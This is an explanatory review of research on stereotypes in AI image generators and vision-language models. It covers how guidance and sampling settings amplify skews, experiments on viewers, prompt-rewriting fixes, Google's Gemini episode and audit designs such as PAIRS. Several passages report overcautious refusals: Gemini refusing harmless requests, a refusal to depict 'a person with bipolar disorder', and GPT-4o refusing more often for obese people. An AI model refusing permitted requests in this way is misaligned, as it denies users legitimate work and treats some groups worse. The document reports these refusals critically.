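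For clear-cut attributes, such as "male" and "eyeglasses" for faces, the share changed by an average of 0.71 percentage points for faces and 0.98 for clothes. For attributes that lie on a spectrum, such as "young", "attractive" and "heavy makeup", the changes were 3.25 and 4.73 points. Zhang and colleagues trace much of the difference to the classifier. Many faces fall near its dividing line between young and not young, so a slight change in the pictures moves a lot of them across, while few fall near the line between wearing glasses and not wearing them.

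The attributes of the celebrities are real, but this is only indirect evidence about stereotypes because the study measured how often each attribute appeared overall, not how strongly it was associated with a job or any other attribute. It also ignored whether each attribute became more or less common. The result for large diffusion models may not hold for other designs. Attribute frequencies shifted more in a smaller diffusion model and in BigGAN, an older type of generator, even though BigGAN's image quality was nearly as good.

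*Gaussian Harmony* (2023) reports that a diffusion model trained on equal numbers of male and female faces still generated more men than women. Because the training data was balanced, the imbalance must have come from either the model or the software that labelled its images. A model trained on the full, unbalanced version of the same face collection also generated a smaller share of people over 40 than the collection contained.

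### Guidance in working image generators

Kim and colleagues next measured real social attributes in three text-to-image models, using 33 jobs and five guidance scales for each model. In FLUX.2, a recent open model, the share of women for a job varied by an average of 15.9 percentage points across the guidance scales. They then replaced the empty prompt with one adjusted for each job to keep the share of women steady, which reduced the range to 8.4 points with little change in image quality. The experiment measures how much guidance changes the outputs, but it can't test whether the unguided outputs match the training data, because FLUX.2's developers haven't published that data.

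Raising guidance amplified gender imbalances more consistently for mostly male jobs than for mostly female ones. Kim and colleagues compared low and high guidance for 25 of the jobs, using four wordings of each prompt. In FLUX.2, higher guidance increased the real-world majority gender's share of the images in 96% of cases for mostly male jobs, but in only 40% for mostly female jobs. In Stable Diffusion 3, the figures were 75% and 71%, though the increases were larger for the mostly male jobs.

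Kim and colleagues attribute this to both models drawing mostly women when the prompt is empty. Guidance pushes away from whatever the empty prompt would produce, so it pushes towards men. In the idealised formula, if the empty prompt gives 60% women, a job that is evenly split without guidance falls to 40% women at w = 2. In the real models, guidance generally raised the share of women only in jobs that were already more than about 60% women without it. When the researchers shifted the empty prompt towards men, that threshold fell to 52% in Stable Diffusion 3 and 50% in FLUX.2. Attempts to balance the training data may have caused the models' lean towards women, though the researchers couldn't check this.

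This may partly explain why Gupta and Brown found too few women even in jobs done mostly by women. It can't be the whole reason, because they found a larger shortage in Stable Diffusion 1.5, where the dividing line was below 50% and guidance would, if anything, push an evenly split job towards women.

The effect of guidance on race is harder to predict. In Stable Diffusion 3, Kim and colleagues found that guidance increased the largest racial group's share in images of authors but reduced it in images of singers and scientists. The changes were at least as large as those for gender, but the study again had no training baseline. The comparisons with LAION by Friedrich and colleagues and Seshadri and colleagues covered only gender, so there is very little evidence on whether generators amplify racial skews in their data.

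Changing the guidance scale won't necessarily remove a strong skew. Rahman and colleagues audited Stable Diffusion 1.5 over a range of scales and found that images of lawyers stayed strongly male and images of librarians strongly female, while images of scientists stayed close to evenly split. Their librarian prompt described a "friendly" person in a "cozy" library, which may have increased the skew. To save time, they based their final conclusions on a small model trained to predict the gender scores without generating the images. It was about 19 times faster and reproduced the main patterns, but its predictions were less reliable for some scales and prompts.

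### Steps and added noise

The number of steps used to remove the noise also affects whether a model amplifies its training data. *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2026) kept each trained model fixed and varied only the settings for generating images. One set of models learned from images of digits on coloured backgrounds, where most examples of each digit had the same colour. The same model showed digits with their usual colour less often than in the training data when it used few steps, and more often when it used many, amplifying the association.

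Roos and colleagues suggest that taking few steps causes small numerical errors early in the process, which lead to rarer kinds of picture. Adding fresh noise also changed the results, but only during a middle part of the process, presumably when the model determines the colour.

They repeated some of the tests on a dataset of face photographs whose makers had chosen the pictures so that nearly all the young people were women and nearly all the old people were men. Age and gender are real social attributes, but the link between them was artificial. Stronger guidance and more steps both increased the association in the generated images. It is less clear whether the association became stronger than in the training data, because the paper gives the training figure as 95% in one place and 99.5% in another.

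The only test with a stereotype from the web used Stable Diffusion 2.1 and the prompt "a portrait photo of a lawyer". Raising the number of steps from 6 to 250 increased the share of men from 94.9% to 98.7%, which cut the share of women by about three quarters. Image quality stopped improving long before the share of men stopped rising, so a developer could use fewer steps and lose little quality, though about 95% of the lawyers would still be men. Roos and colleagues did not estimate the share of men among lawyers in LAION, because that would have required matching captions to the prompt as Seshadri and colleagues did. The result therefore shows that the settings change the skew, but not whether any of them amplifies the training data.

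## When a stereotyped image does harm, and what it should show instead

If a generator draws a man 95% of the time when asked for a lawyer, an auditor can try to estimate how much of the skew came from the training data and how much the model added. Neither figure shows whether the pictures harm anyone. Barocas, Crawford, Shapiro and Wallach distinguished two kinds of harm in *The Problem with Bias* (2017). A system does allocative harm when it withholds a resource or an opportunity, as when a hiring tool rejects qualified women. It does representational harm when it depicts a group unfavourably, demeans it or ignores its existence. An image generator doesn't hand out jobs or loans, so a complaint about its pictures of lawyers has to rest on the depiction itself or on how it affects what viewers think and do.

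The usual argument for changing such a system has four steps:

1. The images depart from a fitting baseline.
2. People who see them change their beliefs or choices as a result.
3. That change wrongs or disadvantages someone.
4. Developers should therefore change the images.

In *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers often measure associations and simply assume they do harm.

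### Which departures count

There is little doubt that generated images of jobs often differ from the workforce. In *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*, Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026) report a preregistered analysis of 1,344 images from DALL-E, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. They found bias both in how often women appeared and in how the images presented them, and its extent varied between prompts and platforms.

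Choosing a suitable baseline is harder. In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2025) gave Stable Diffusion XL the prompt "a photo of a person" 10,000 times. Their software labelled 65% of the people as male and 47% as white. In a sample of 88,714 faces from LAION-5B, the web collection they used to represent the training data, men and women appeared equally often and 63% of the faces were white. Measured against that sample, the model draws too many men and too few white people, though few critics would call the second difference a fault.

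The sample also reflects only imperfectly what the model learned about the word "person". AlDahoul and colleagues kept images tagged with any of five keywords, including "woman" and "man", but the prompt did not mention gender.

Counting how often each group appears misses some objectionable stereotypes. AlDahoul and colleagues generated 1,000 images for each of six racial groups and measured how alike the faces in each group were, using the cosine similarity of their embeddings. Middle Eastern faces were the most alike, with an average similarity of 0.61, and White faces were the least. Nearly all the Middle Eastern men had beards and traditional clothes. After the researchers retrained the model on more varied photographs, the average similarity for Middle Eastern faces fell to 0.41.

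### Whether generated images change what people believe

Experiments with search results found that pictures can shift people's estimates of who does a job, at least briefly. Several newer experiments use generated images instead.

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) used Stable Diffusion to make portraits of financial managers. White men appeared in 85% of the portraits, although men of all races hold only 44.3% of these jobs in the United States and about half in Britain. The experiment's 100 participants looked at sets of six faces, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. After 100 choices, some participants viewed the generated portraits, three at a time for a second and a half, while a control group viewed fractals. Everyone then repeated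 the task.

Participants chose white men 32.4% of the time before seeing the portraits and 38.2% afterwards. In the control group, the share fell slightly, from 28.4% to 27.3%. The two changes differ by seven percentage points, which is close to a medium effect (d = 0.46), but the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1 to 13 points. The portraits also made participants' choices less accurate about gender. Participants picked a man of any race 54% of the time before seeing the portraits and 58% afterwards.

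Glickman and Sharot obtained a similar result in a follow-up experiment, but they did not test how long the change lasts. Another of their experiments suggests that influence can build up with repetition. People judged whether the 12 faces in a picture looked more sad or more happy on average. The correct answer was "sad" for half of the pictures. The first participants answered "sad" 53% of the time, and a neural network trained on their answers did so 65% of the time. New participants then judged 300 pictures and saw the network's answer after each of their own. Their share of "sad" answers rose from 50% before they saw any of the network's answers to 61% in the last of six rounds. The share hardly changed among people who saw other people's answers instead. These were quick judgements of facial expressions, so it is uncertain whether beliefs about social groups would change in the same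 way.

AlDahoul and colleagues ran four survey experiments with Americans. Participants looked at six generated images and then estimated, depending on the experiment, the share of a profession that is white, the share that is male, the share of Middle Eastern men with beards, or the share of Middle Eastern women who cover their heads. Some participants saw uniform images from the ordinary model, such as six male accountants, and others saw mixed images from the retrained versions. For each question, another 135 people gave an estimate without seeing any images.

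The mixed images lowered all four estimates. The uniform images raised every estimate except the white share of chefs, dietitians and journalists. Whether the researchers attributed the images to AI or to an artist made no significant difference. They planned for samples large enough to detect a medium effect (d = 0.5), and participants answered straight after seeing the images.

AlDahoul and colleagues describe the lower estimates as less biased, but they did not compare them with the true figures. Seeing images of six accountants, three of them women, will tend to pull an estimate towards 50% whatever the real share is. Participants had also just noted the apparent gender and race, or the beard or head covering, of the person in each image, so many could have guessed what the final question was testing.

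Sim, Brigham and colleagues (2025), in *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans' Implicit Bias*, found much less effect in three studies with 1,881 Americans. Participants, who believed they were evaluating a new image generator, chose prompts from a list and saw four images for each of 12 jobs, such as nurse and physicist. They then took an implicit association test of how strongly they linked men with brilliance and women with friendliness. In the first study, participants who saw only stereotypical images scored 0.18 and a comparison group that saw only objects scored 0.20, so the stereotypical images did not strengthen the association.

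Images that reversed the stereotype, showing male nurses and female physicists, initially seemed to have a stronger effect. The table gives their effect compared with the group that saw only objects. A positive effect size means a weaker association between men and brilliance.

| Study | Participants analysed | Score after objects only | Score after reversed stereotypes | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
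| 1 | 833 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 523 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 525 | 0.14 | 0.17 | −0.08 |

Only the first of these effects was statistically significant. The three effects average about 0.11, with a margin of error of roughly 0.12, so the true effect could be zero. The images also did not meaningfully change what participants openly said about men, women and intelligence. Sim and colleagues suggest the association was already strong and the exposure too brief to strengthen it.

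These results can be reconciled. Participants changed their answers when asked how common something is or who is likely to hold a job, which pictures seem to give evidence about, but changed little when tested on what they associate with men and women in general. The second step of the argument is therefore fairly well supported for estimates made within minutes of seeing the images, but remains mostly a conjecture for lasting attitudes.

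Images can also affect choices without changing anyone's beliefs. Gao, Xia and Zhong (2025), in *Stereotypes in Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content*, collected 1,110 images from ChatGPT, Midjourney and Canva and ran five preregistered experiments with 2,994 American adults. The more stereotypical images a set contained, the more likely participants were to choose one. A designer who needs a picture of an engineer for a brochure and gets four men will probably publish a man, whatever the designer thinks about engineers. Participants who were made aware of the problem corrected for stereotypes they considered harmful, but not for those they considered harmless.

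### Who is harmed, and by what

A change in belief isn't automatically a harm. Someone who learns from accurate pictures that most software developers are men has learned something true. Showing harm requires evidence that people lose out or feel wronged, or a reason to think the depiction is wrong in itself.

The best evidence on how people feel comes from research on recognition models. Wang and colleagues asked 80 people which objects Americans stereotypically associate with women or men. The objects were the 80 kinds in the COCO image dataset, and each person judged only some of them. For 13 objects, including handbags and ovens for women and ties and trucks for men, more than half of those asked saw a stereotype. Nobody saw one for keyboards, which Zhao and colleagues had listed among their problematic cases, so a model can evidently amplify an association that few people would recognise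 as a stereotype.

Wang and colleagues then distinguished pragmatic harm, a measurable change in beliefs, attitudes or behaviour towards a group, from experiential harm, which is what people report feeling. To test for pragmatic harm, they showed 600 people a page of photo-search results containing mistakes. Some participants saw pictures of women wrongly labelled as containing an object such as an oven. Others saw the same error on pictures of men, or pictures wrongly labelled as containing a neutral object, such as a bowl. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found no significant differences in participants' beliefs or attitudes, or in how they tagged new photographs.

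Participants did report experiential harm. In two further surveys, people rated how harmful different errors were, from 0 (no harm) to 9. The table shows how much higher they rated errors that reinforced a stereotype than two other kinds of error. A minus sign means they rated the reinforcing errors as less harmful.

| Survey | Compared with | Women's ratings | Men's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO objects, 100 people | neutral errors | +1.06 | +0.18 (not significant) |
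| COCO objects, 100 people | errors that violate a stereotype | +0.73 | −0.16 (not significant) |
| Wider range of objects, 300 people | neutral errors | +0.67 | +0.33 |
| Wider range of objects, 300 people | errors that violate a stereotype | +0.25 | −0.34 |

The differences are small, about one point or less, and asking people directly how harmful an error is may encourage them to find harm in it. But women rated the reinforcing errors as worse in all four comparisons.

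As the last row shows, men were more bothered by errors that violated a stereotype. The strongest objections concerned things people wear, such as lipstick wrongly detected on a man. Wang and colleagues suspect that these reactions reflect anxiety about masculinity or hostility to transgender people, and argue that developers should give these objections less weight. They conclude that reported harm can't be the only guide. That seems right, but it means that a survey can't settle the third step by itself, because deciding which complaints deserve a remedy requires a moral standard from outside the survey.

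Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, propose a standard for systems that generate language. They define a social hierarchy as an arrangement that gives some groups more power, status or opportunity than others, and say an output does representational harm when it helps entrench a harmful one. They hold that this harm happens when a system produces the output, while effects on people's beliefs or feelings may come then or later. An output stereotypes a group, even in flattering terms, if it presents the members as alike, as different from other people, and as authentic members because they share some trait. The nearly identical Middle Eastern men that AlDahoul and colleagues found would fit this definition well, if it extends to pictures.

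By this standard, two equally inaccurate sets of images might not be equally harmful. For example, DALL-E 3's images of surgeons, which mostly showed women, don't reinforce the idea that surgery is a man's job. But they may do a different kind of harm, since a viewer could conclude that women face no barriers in surgery.

The claim that harm occurs at the moment of output is harder to accept, because it seems to imply that a picture deleted before anyone sees it has already entrenched a hierarchy. Chien and Danks take a less demanding position in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms* (2024), arguing that definitions of harm based on behaviour are too narrow and should also cover effects on what people think and feel. On their view, somebody still has to be affected, but the effect need not show up in a hiring decision.

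An insult can wrong its target even if nobody who hears it believes it. A search engine that returns pornography for "black girls", or an image generator that gives "a thug" dark skin, can be criticized on similar grounds, without experiments showing how it affects viewers. A set of images of engineers that shows 10% women instead of 15% doesn't insult anyone in particular, so any objection to that gap has to rest mainly on its effects, for which there is less evidence.

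Reducing one representational harm can increase another. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023) identifies four types of these harms in image-tagging systems and shows that attempts to reduce some of them may conflict. For example, if a photo service drops the tag "woman" to avoid misgendering anyone, pictures of female scientists become harder to find.

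### Four possible targets

Even if a skewed set of images does harm, a developer still has to decide what to show instead. Sim and colleagues asked the 525 participants in their third study to choose a policy for pictures of jobs. Matching the real numbers of women and men was the choice of 44%, while 32% wanted equal numbers and 18% said it didn't matter. Only 4% wanted images that counter stereotypes, and 1% wanted exaggerated differences. Women were more likely to favour equal numbers if they had just seen balanced or reversed images, but men's preferences did not shift. These results suggest that no single target would satisfy most users, though they can't establish which target is right.

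Matching a model's images to its training data makes sense for finding faults in training or generation, or for a historian who wants to see how a particular archive depicts people. There is little reason to make it the rule for the public, because nobody chose the mix of people on the web to represent anything. AlDahoul and colleagues' figures for "a photo of a person" show how arbitrary the results would be. If the model matched their LAION sample, women's share would rise from 35% to 50%, but white people's share would rise from 47% to 63% and every other racial group's share would fall.

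Image models could show the actual mix of people who do a job. Viewers appear to treat images as evidence about who does a job, so accurate images should mislead them least. An illustrator working on a report about the labour market has good reason to want accurate images.

It is hard to decide which population the images should match. People labelled as Asian or Indian made up about 8% of AlDahoul and colleagues' images. That is close to the proportion of Americans with Asian ancestry, but far below the proportion of the world's people who live in East, South and Southeast Asia, which is more than half. For some prompts, no suitable statistics exist. Arrest records, the obvious source for "a criminal", would partly reflect whom the police arrest rather than who commits crimes.

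A generator that matches real proportions can also produce a page of images that looks stereotyped. Women are about 20% of American software developers. If a generator drew each developer at random from that population, a set of four pictures would show only men about 40% of the time (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). The user would see an all-male profession and could not tell that the generator was accurate on average.

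Aiming for equal shares of each group avoids disputes about statistics. It works best for pictures of what people could do, such as those in a careers leaflet for schoolchildren, where existing imbalances are a poor guide. With equal shares of women and men, four developers would all be men only about 6% of the time.

What counts as equal depends on how the groups are defined. AlDahoul and colleagues combined East Asian and Southeast Asian people into one of six categories, so equal shares give them a sixth of the images. If the researchers had kept the two groups separate, as their source data did, the same rule would have given them two-sevenths, or 29%. Equal shares also erase real differences that have nothing to do with unfairness. The ordinary version of Stable Diffusion XL showed 92% of sushi chefs as Asian, while the version retrained for equal shares showed 17%, which would be unrealistic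 for a restaurant in Osaka.

The last option is to fit the image to the user's context. A prompt for a nurse in Lagos calls for different people from a prompt for a nurse in Oslo, and a user who asks for a female mechanic should get one. This approach works well for the Osaka restaurant. But many prompts provide no context, and a system that looks for clues elsewhere can produce a new stereotype, as Meta's generator did when it added Pakistani flags to pictures of politicians. Following the user's context can also lead to a harmful image, since a propagandist may want the very stereotype that a developer wants to avoid.

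Context therefore helps developers choose between the other targets. Accurate proportions are better when a picture will inform people about the world, and a varied mix is better when the role is open to anyone and the user has expressed no preference. Context is not a complete answer, because developers still need a default for vague prompts.

### How prompt rewriting works

Developers have often changed their generators' images by altering the prompt. In *Reducing Bias and Improving Safety in DALL·E 2* (July 2022), OpenAI announced a technique for prompts that describe a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". OpenAI said it wanted the images to reflect the diversity of the world's population. It did not explain the method, but users who asked for a person holding a sign reported that words such as "black" and "female" sometimes appeared on the sign, which suggested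 the system was adding them to the prompt.

OpenAI described a more elaborate version in its October 2023 system card for DALL-E 3. A language model expands the user's request and adds details about people the prompt leaves vague. OpenAI acknowledged that, by default, the images still tended to show people who looked white, female and young, and to reflect a Western point of view.

AlDahoul and colleagues built a simple system of this kind and published its instructions. GPT-4 reads the prompt and answers four questions: whether it mentions a profession, who is doing the job, whether it mentions a nationality, race or ethnicity, and what the person's gender is. If race or gender is missing, the system adds one at random. Stable Diffusion XL then generates an image from the expanded prompt.

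| Prompt | Group counted | Original prompt | Rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | women | 5% | 50% |
| Nurse | women | 99% | 50% |
| Security guard | Black people | 88% | 18% |
| Sushi chef | Asian people | 92% | 18% |

The method is precise, takes few resources, and works without access to the image model's internals. But it applies the same correction to stereotypes and reasonable expectations, as the last two rows show. Smith and colleagues call prompt changes a superficial patch because the model's associations remain. If a user reaches the model without the rewriting step, it produces the stereotyped images again. The rewriting can also hide a disagreement between the user and the company, because users may never see the words the system added.

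### One rule for every prompt

In February 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini began generating images of people, but it applied a rule about diversity without regard to context. Users soon posted historically false pictures it had made, including Black and Asian people in 1943 German military uniforms and women as nineteenth-century American senators. Google then suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people.

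Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation on 23 February in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because its users live all over the world and someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to be one ethnicity. The tuning did not account for prompts that clearly should not produce a range. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan said that a user who specifies a type of person, or a cultural or historical setting, should get an accurate picture. He did not say whether the tuning involved rewriting prompts, as many outside observers suspected.

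The rule was reasonable for football players but failed for the soldiers, because a prompt can imply race without stating it. "A German soldier in 1943" doesn't mention race, but the date and the army largely determine it. The instructions AlDahoul and colleagues wrote for GPT-4 have the same gap. They cover profession, nationality, race and gender, but not the period, so a request for a medieval knight would presumably produce one of random race and gender.

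The false images were also harmful, even though they erred toward inclusion. The Senate had no women until 1922, and a picture showing women as senators a century earlier hides their exclusion. Corvi and colleagues define erasure partly as presenting a hierarchy as simpler or more uniform than it is, and Gemini's images of senators come close to that. An attempt to avoid one representational harm produced another, much as Katzman and colleagues had warned.

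Refusing to draw people avoids false pictures but causes other harm. Smith and colleagues cite a user who asked for a photograph of "a person with bipolar disorder" and got a message that the request might break the rules. If a system refuses to depict a group, the group disappears from its images, and users may infer that belonging to it is shameful.

Google began restoring images of people in August 2024, starting with paying subscribers and a newer model, Imagen 3. Google said it had improved its tests and product principles, and it continued to block photorealistic images of identifiable individuals. In its March 2025 system card for GPT-4o's image generator, OpenAI reported that the generator showed less demographic bias than DALL-E 3 but still had problems with representation in some cases. OpenAI planned to add more varied examples to the model's later training. That approach could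 weaken the associations that prompt rewriting leaves in place, but the developer still has to choose which people the examples show for each kind of request.

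## How to audit a large vision-language model for stereotypes

Many large vision-language models can now generate images of people as well as write about them, and an outside auditor usually sees only the inputs and outputs. Under these conditions, a sound audit needs a stated baseline, varied prompts, a separate measure for each direction of influence, a check on the labeller and a realistic margin of error, but few published audits have all of these.

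### Setting a baseline and a pass mark

For generated images, the auditor first has to choose a baseline that suits their purpose. If the baseline is the workforce, one job title can still match several official categories. Gupta and Brown used 46% as the real share of women among cleaners, but that figure averages janitors (about 29% women) and housekeeping cleaners (about 89%). Their 48% for scientists covers both physicists (about 20%) and psychologists (about 75%). When several figures are plausible, an audit should report the gap from each. Women made up only 8% to 20% of the generated cleaners, so they were underrepresented whichever cleaner figure is used.

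A second decision is how to separate a group's over- or under-representation across all jobs from the exaggeration of stereotypes. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) separated the two in more than 1.5 million descriptions of imaginary workers in 41 US occupations, written by four language models. The models over-represented women, Asian and Hispanic workers, under-represented white and Black workers, and exaggerated stereotypes for most groups. Stereotypes looked weaker for Black workers, but only because the models generated almost no Black workers in typical occupations. An auditor of images can plot a group's share of the pictures against its share of the workforce across many jobs. A line that is too low throughout indicates under-representation, and one that is too steep indicates exaggeration.

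An audit also needs a rule for passing or failing. Smith and colleagues found that many audits of image generators name an ideal, such as equal shares, and measure the distance from it without saying how much distance is acceptable. Without such a rule, auditors may pass any model that shows "no significant difference" from the ideal, a result that is more likely when the sample is small. A better rule is to pass a model only if the whole confidence interval lies within a stated distance of the target, say ten percentage points, because the interval from a small, noisy audit would be too wide to pass.

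### One scene, two people

The main design for auditing models that take images as input uses counterfactual images, which differ only in the perceived gender or race of the person shown. The auditor asks the model the same question about each image and compares the answers to see whether a person's appearance changes what the model says about their role. Checking whether the setting changes the gender the model reports requires a separate test with pictures that hide the person's gender.

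In *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models*, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2024) built PAIRS, a small set of matched images. They used the image generator Midjourney to make 50 ambiguous scenes, each in four versions showing a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman. In 20 of the scenes, the person could plausibly hold either of two jobs, one done mostly by men and the other mostly by women. For example, a person in hospital scrubs could be a doctor or a nurse.

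The question names both jobs and includes an instruction to choose one. Choosing the job done mostly by men scores 1, choosing the job done mostly by women scores −1, and a refusal or any other answer scores 0. The model answers three times for each image. Here is an invented result for one pair.

| Image | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man in scrubs | doctor (1) | doctor (1) | refusal (0) | 0.67 |
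| Woman in scrubs | nurse (−1) | doctor (1) | nurse (−1) | −0.33 |

The gap is 0.67 − (−0.33) = 1.00, half the largest possible gap. Fraser and Kiritchenko averaged over 20 scenes, two racial groups and three runs, so each model's score for each gender is an average of 120 responses.

The baseline is the model's answer about the other picture. Fraser and Kiritchenko count two kinds of result as unbiased. The model may decline to choose, or guess at random, so that both scores are near zero, or it may rely on a clue in the scene, such as an expensive watch, and give the same answers whoever is wearing it.

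This standard deliberately ignores some real statistics. In the US figures that Fraser and Kiritchenko cite, women are 88.9% of nurses and 40.8% of doctors. If there are three nurses for every doctor, a man in scrubs has about a 64% chance of being a doctor, and a woman in scrubs has about a 13% chance. A model that called every man a doctor and every woman a nurse would be correct about 81% of the time, compared with 75% for a model that always said "nurse", but it would get the worst possible score on the test. An auditor who uses PAIRS is judging that a six-point gain in accuracy doesn't justify calling every female doctor a nurse.

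All four models in the study (LLaVA, mPLUG-Owl, InstructBLIP and miniGPT-4) were significantly more likely to link men than women with the mostly male jobs. They tended to label a man in a headset a systems administrator and a woman in one a receptionist. Fraser and Kiritchenko also asked the models five questions about the social status of people in 20 everyday scenes, such as cooking or riding a bus. Three of the models rated white people higher, but the difference was significant for only two. All four were more likely to place white people in the suburbs and Black people in the inner city.

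Each of the last ten scenes could be read as criminal or innocent, such as a person by a window who could be a burglar or the homeowner. No model's choices differed significantly by race, but with so few scenes, the test could have missed a substantial difference. If the difference varied between scenes with a standard deviation of 0.5, the true average difference would have to be about 0.5, a quarter of the possible range, for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

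### Forced choices and open-ended answers

Fraser and Kiritchenko got a different result from the same ten scenes when they asked the models to describe the picture, write a story or speak as the person shown. In a scene of a person in an orange jumpsuit by a chain-link fence, all four models used words about crime or prison distinctively for the Black man, three did so for the white man, and none did for the white woman. When the person was Black in two other scenes, one with a baseball bat and one with a ski mask, mPLUG-Owl mentioned a gun that wasn't in the picture. In the ski mask scene, however, miniGPT-4 described only the white man as a criminal. Five of the ten scenes produced no obvious differences.

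Open-ended answers are closer to what users ask for, but they are harder to score. Fraser and Kiritchenko compared how often each word appeared in the text about one group and in the text about the others:

score = log₂(rate for this group / rate for the other groups).

They kept words that appeared at least three times and scored above 0.6, which means the word's rate was at least about 1.5 times as high for one person as for the other three. Chance can easily produce such a score. If the four versions of a scene get equal amounts of text, a word scores 0.85 when it appears three times for one person and five times in total for the other three. The lists are therefore a good way to find possible stereotypes, which the auditor should then test on fresh images.

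It is also less clear what an unbiased story would be. LLaVA gave a Black male runner a childhood in a poor neighbourhood and a white female runner successful parents and a private school. Fraser and Kiritchenko note that ignoring race entirely can mean ignoring discrimination, so a story in which a Black character faces hardship isn't wrong in itself. The charge of stereotyping is stronger when a model gives nearly every Black character a deprived childhood, because the stories together imply that all Black people share the same background.

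Forced choices are easier to score than open-ended answers, but they can produce guesses that the model would not otherwise make. For example, models told to guess called most hairdressers male. An audit needs both formats and should report their results separately, so that readers can distinguish what a model says unprompted from what it says when forced to choose.

### Refusals

A refusal scores zero in PAIRS, so a model that refuses often will look less biased. Suppose one model always answers, and calls 70% of men in scrubs and 30% of women in scrubs doctors. Its scores are 0.40 and −0.40, a gap of 0.80. A second model refuses three times in four but otherwise guesses the same way, so its gap is 0.20. The lower figure is partly right, because the second model makes fewer stereotyped guesses, but when it does guess, it is just as biased as the first.

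On the questions about status, miniGPT-4 refused to answer for 40% of the images of white people and 38% of those of Black people, while InstructBLIP never refused. Excluding refusals would make miniGPT-4's gap about 1.6 times as large and leave InstructBLIP's unchanged. An audit should report the gap both with and without refusals. The gap without refusals has a flaw of its own, because the scenes a model answers questions about may differ between groups.

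Refusals can also be a form of unequal treatment. A much larger study, *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals* (Howard, Fraser and colleagues, 2024), found that OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote less offensive text than five open models. But when asked for five keywords describing a person's characteristics, GPT-4o refused 4% to 6% of the time for images of obese people, about five times its rate for other groups. The researchers suspect that a filter was blocking offensive answers before they could see them. If so, the low toxicity score partly reflects the filter, which spared obese users some insults but gave them worse service. An audit should therefore report each group's refusal rate alongside every bias score.

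### Larger sets and the level of chance

PAIRS took considerable manual work and has only 200 images. Howard, Madasu and colleagues (2023) automated the process with Stable Diffusion in *SocialCounterfactuals*. They wrote 54,080 captions that combined 260 occupations with race, gender and physical characteristics such as obesity, age and tattoos. To keep the scene consistent while the person changed, they made the generator reuse the same internal map of which words affect which parts of the picture. They generated 100 images for each caption, over five million in total, and kept 170,832.

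They then tested six models that match images with text, including CLIP. For each occupation, a model had to pick the best matches for a neutral query such as "a construction worker" from a collection with equal numbers of every group. With six racial groups and two genders, it picked 12 images, so a perfectly even result has one image from each group. The score, called MaxSkew, is

MaxSkew = log(largest group's share / its fair share).

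If the most common group supplies three of the 12 images, it has three times its fair share, and the score is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.10. On the occupations held back for testing, the average score was 1.02 for CLIP, 0.98 for FLAVA and 1.40 for ALIP.

Choosing images at random wouldn't give a MaxSkew of zero. Drawing 12 images at random from a large balanced collection gives an average of about 1.0, because some group nearly always turns up two or three times. CLIP and FLAVA scored about the same as this, although the paper treats all the models as significantly skewed. The fair baseline may be somewhat lower, since near-identical pictures tend to rank together, which spreads the choices across groups. MaxSkew also doesn't measure which group is most overrepresented. A model that favoured Indian men for every job could get the same score as one that favoured a different group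 each time, although only the first has a consistent bias.

The 2024 study used the same images to collect more than 57 million responses. Its main measure is the gap between the highest and lowest toxicity scores that the automated tool Perspective gives to a model's texts about the people in one set. Chance also inflates this measure, especially in larger sets. If the scores varied at random along a bell curve, the expected gap would be 3.1 standard deviations for a set of 10 images and 4.1 for a set of 30. The sets that varied physique and gender had 10 images, and those that varied physique and race had 30. When the open models were asked for five keywords, the average gap was 1.2 to 1.4 times as large in the bigger sets, which set size alone could explain.

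Stronger evidence is that, across so many images, some groups received the worst text more often than chance can explain. Black men and women were two of the 12 groups in the sets varying race and gender, so they would have made up 17% of the extreme cases if these were spread evenly, but they made up 40% to 50%. In the sets varying physique and gender, obese people made up 60% to 80% of the extreme cases, compared with an expected 20%.

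As in PAIRS, the format of the question mattered. When Howard and colleagues asked for numerical ratings of job performance or suitability, they mostly found no meaningful differences by race or gender, though obese people tended to get lower ratings. They also gave the language model inside each system written descriptions in place of the images. The sizes of the toxicity ranges with and without images correlated at 0.50 to 0.77, so some of the bias probably comes from the language model. Instructions to avoid bias helped some models and not others. The most effective instruction reduced the high-end toxicity range by 0.21 in one version of LLaVA but raised it by 0.08 in another.

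### Whether synthetic pairs carry stereotypes of their own

The generators that make counterfactual images have the biases described in earlier sections. If Stable Diffusion dresses a Black man less formally than a white man in the same office, a model that describes him as less professional may be responding to his clothes. In the 2024 word lists, the words that models used disproportionately for Black men include "dreadlocks", "hoodie" and "shirtless", which may accurately describe the pictures, and "jail" and "low-income", which are harder to explain that way.

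Filtering images can narrow the range of people shown. SocialCounterfactuals discarded sets in which CLIP couldn't detect the intended race, gender or physique often enough. This raised the share of images that matched their captions from 90.8% to 97.5% in a manual check, but it also favours people whose characteristics CLIP detects more easily. CLIP was also one of the six models tested, so the comparison between models wasn't neutral.

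Fraser and Kiritchenko checked their image pairs by eye and accept that small differences remain. They argue that a model whose bias grows with trivial changes has a problem anyway. This argument covers random differences, but not differences that consistently favour one group. An auditor can test for those in the backgrounds by covering the person in each image and repeating the question. If the gap between groups remains, the backgrounds differ. Differences in clothes and expression need human raters, who can compare the versions before the auditor tests any model.

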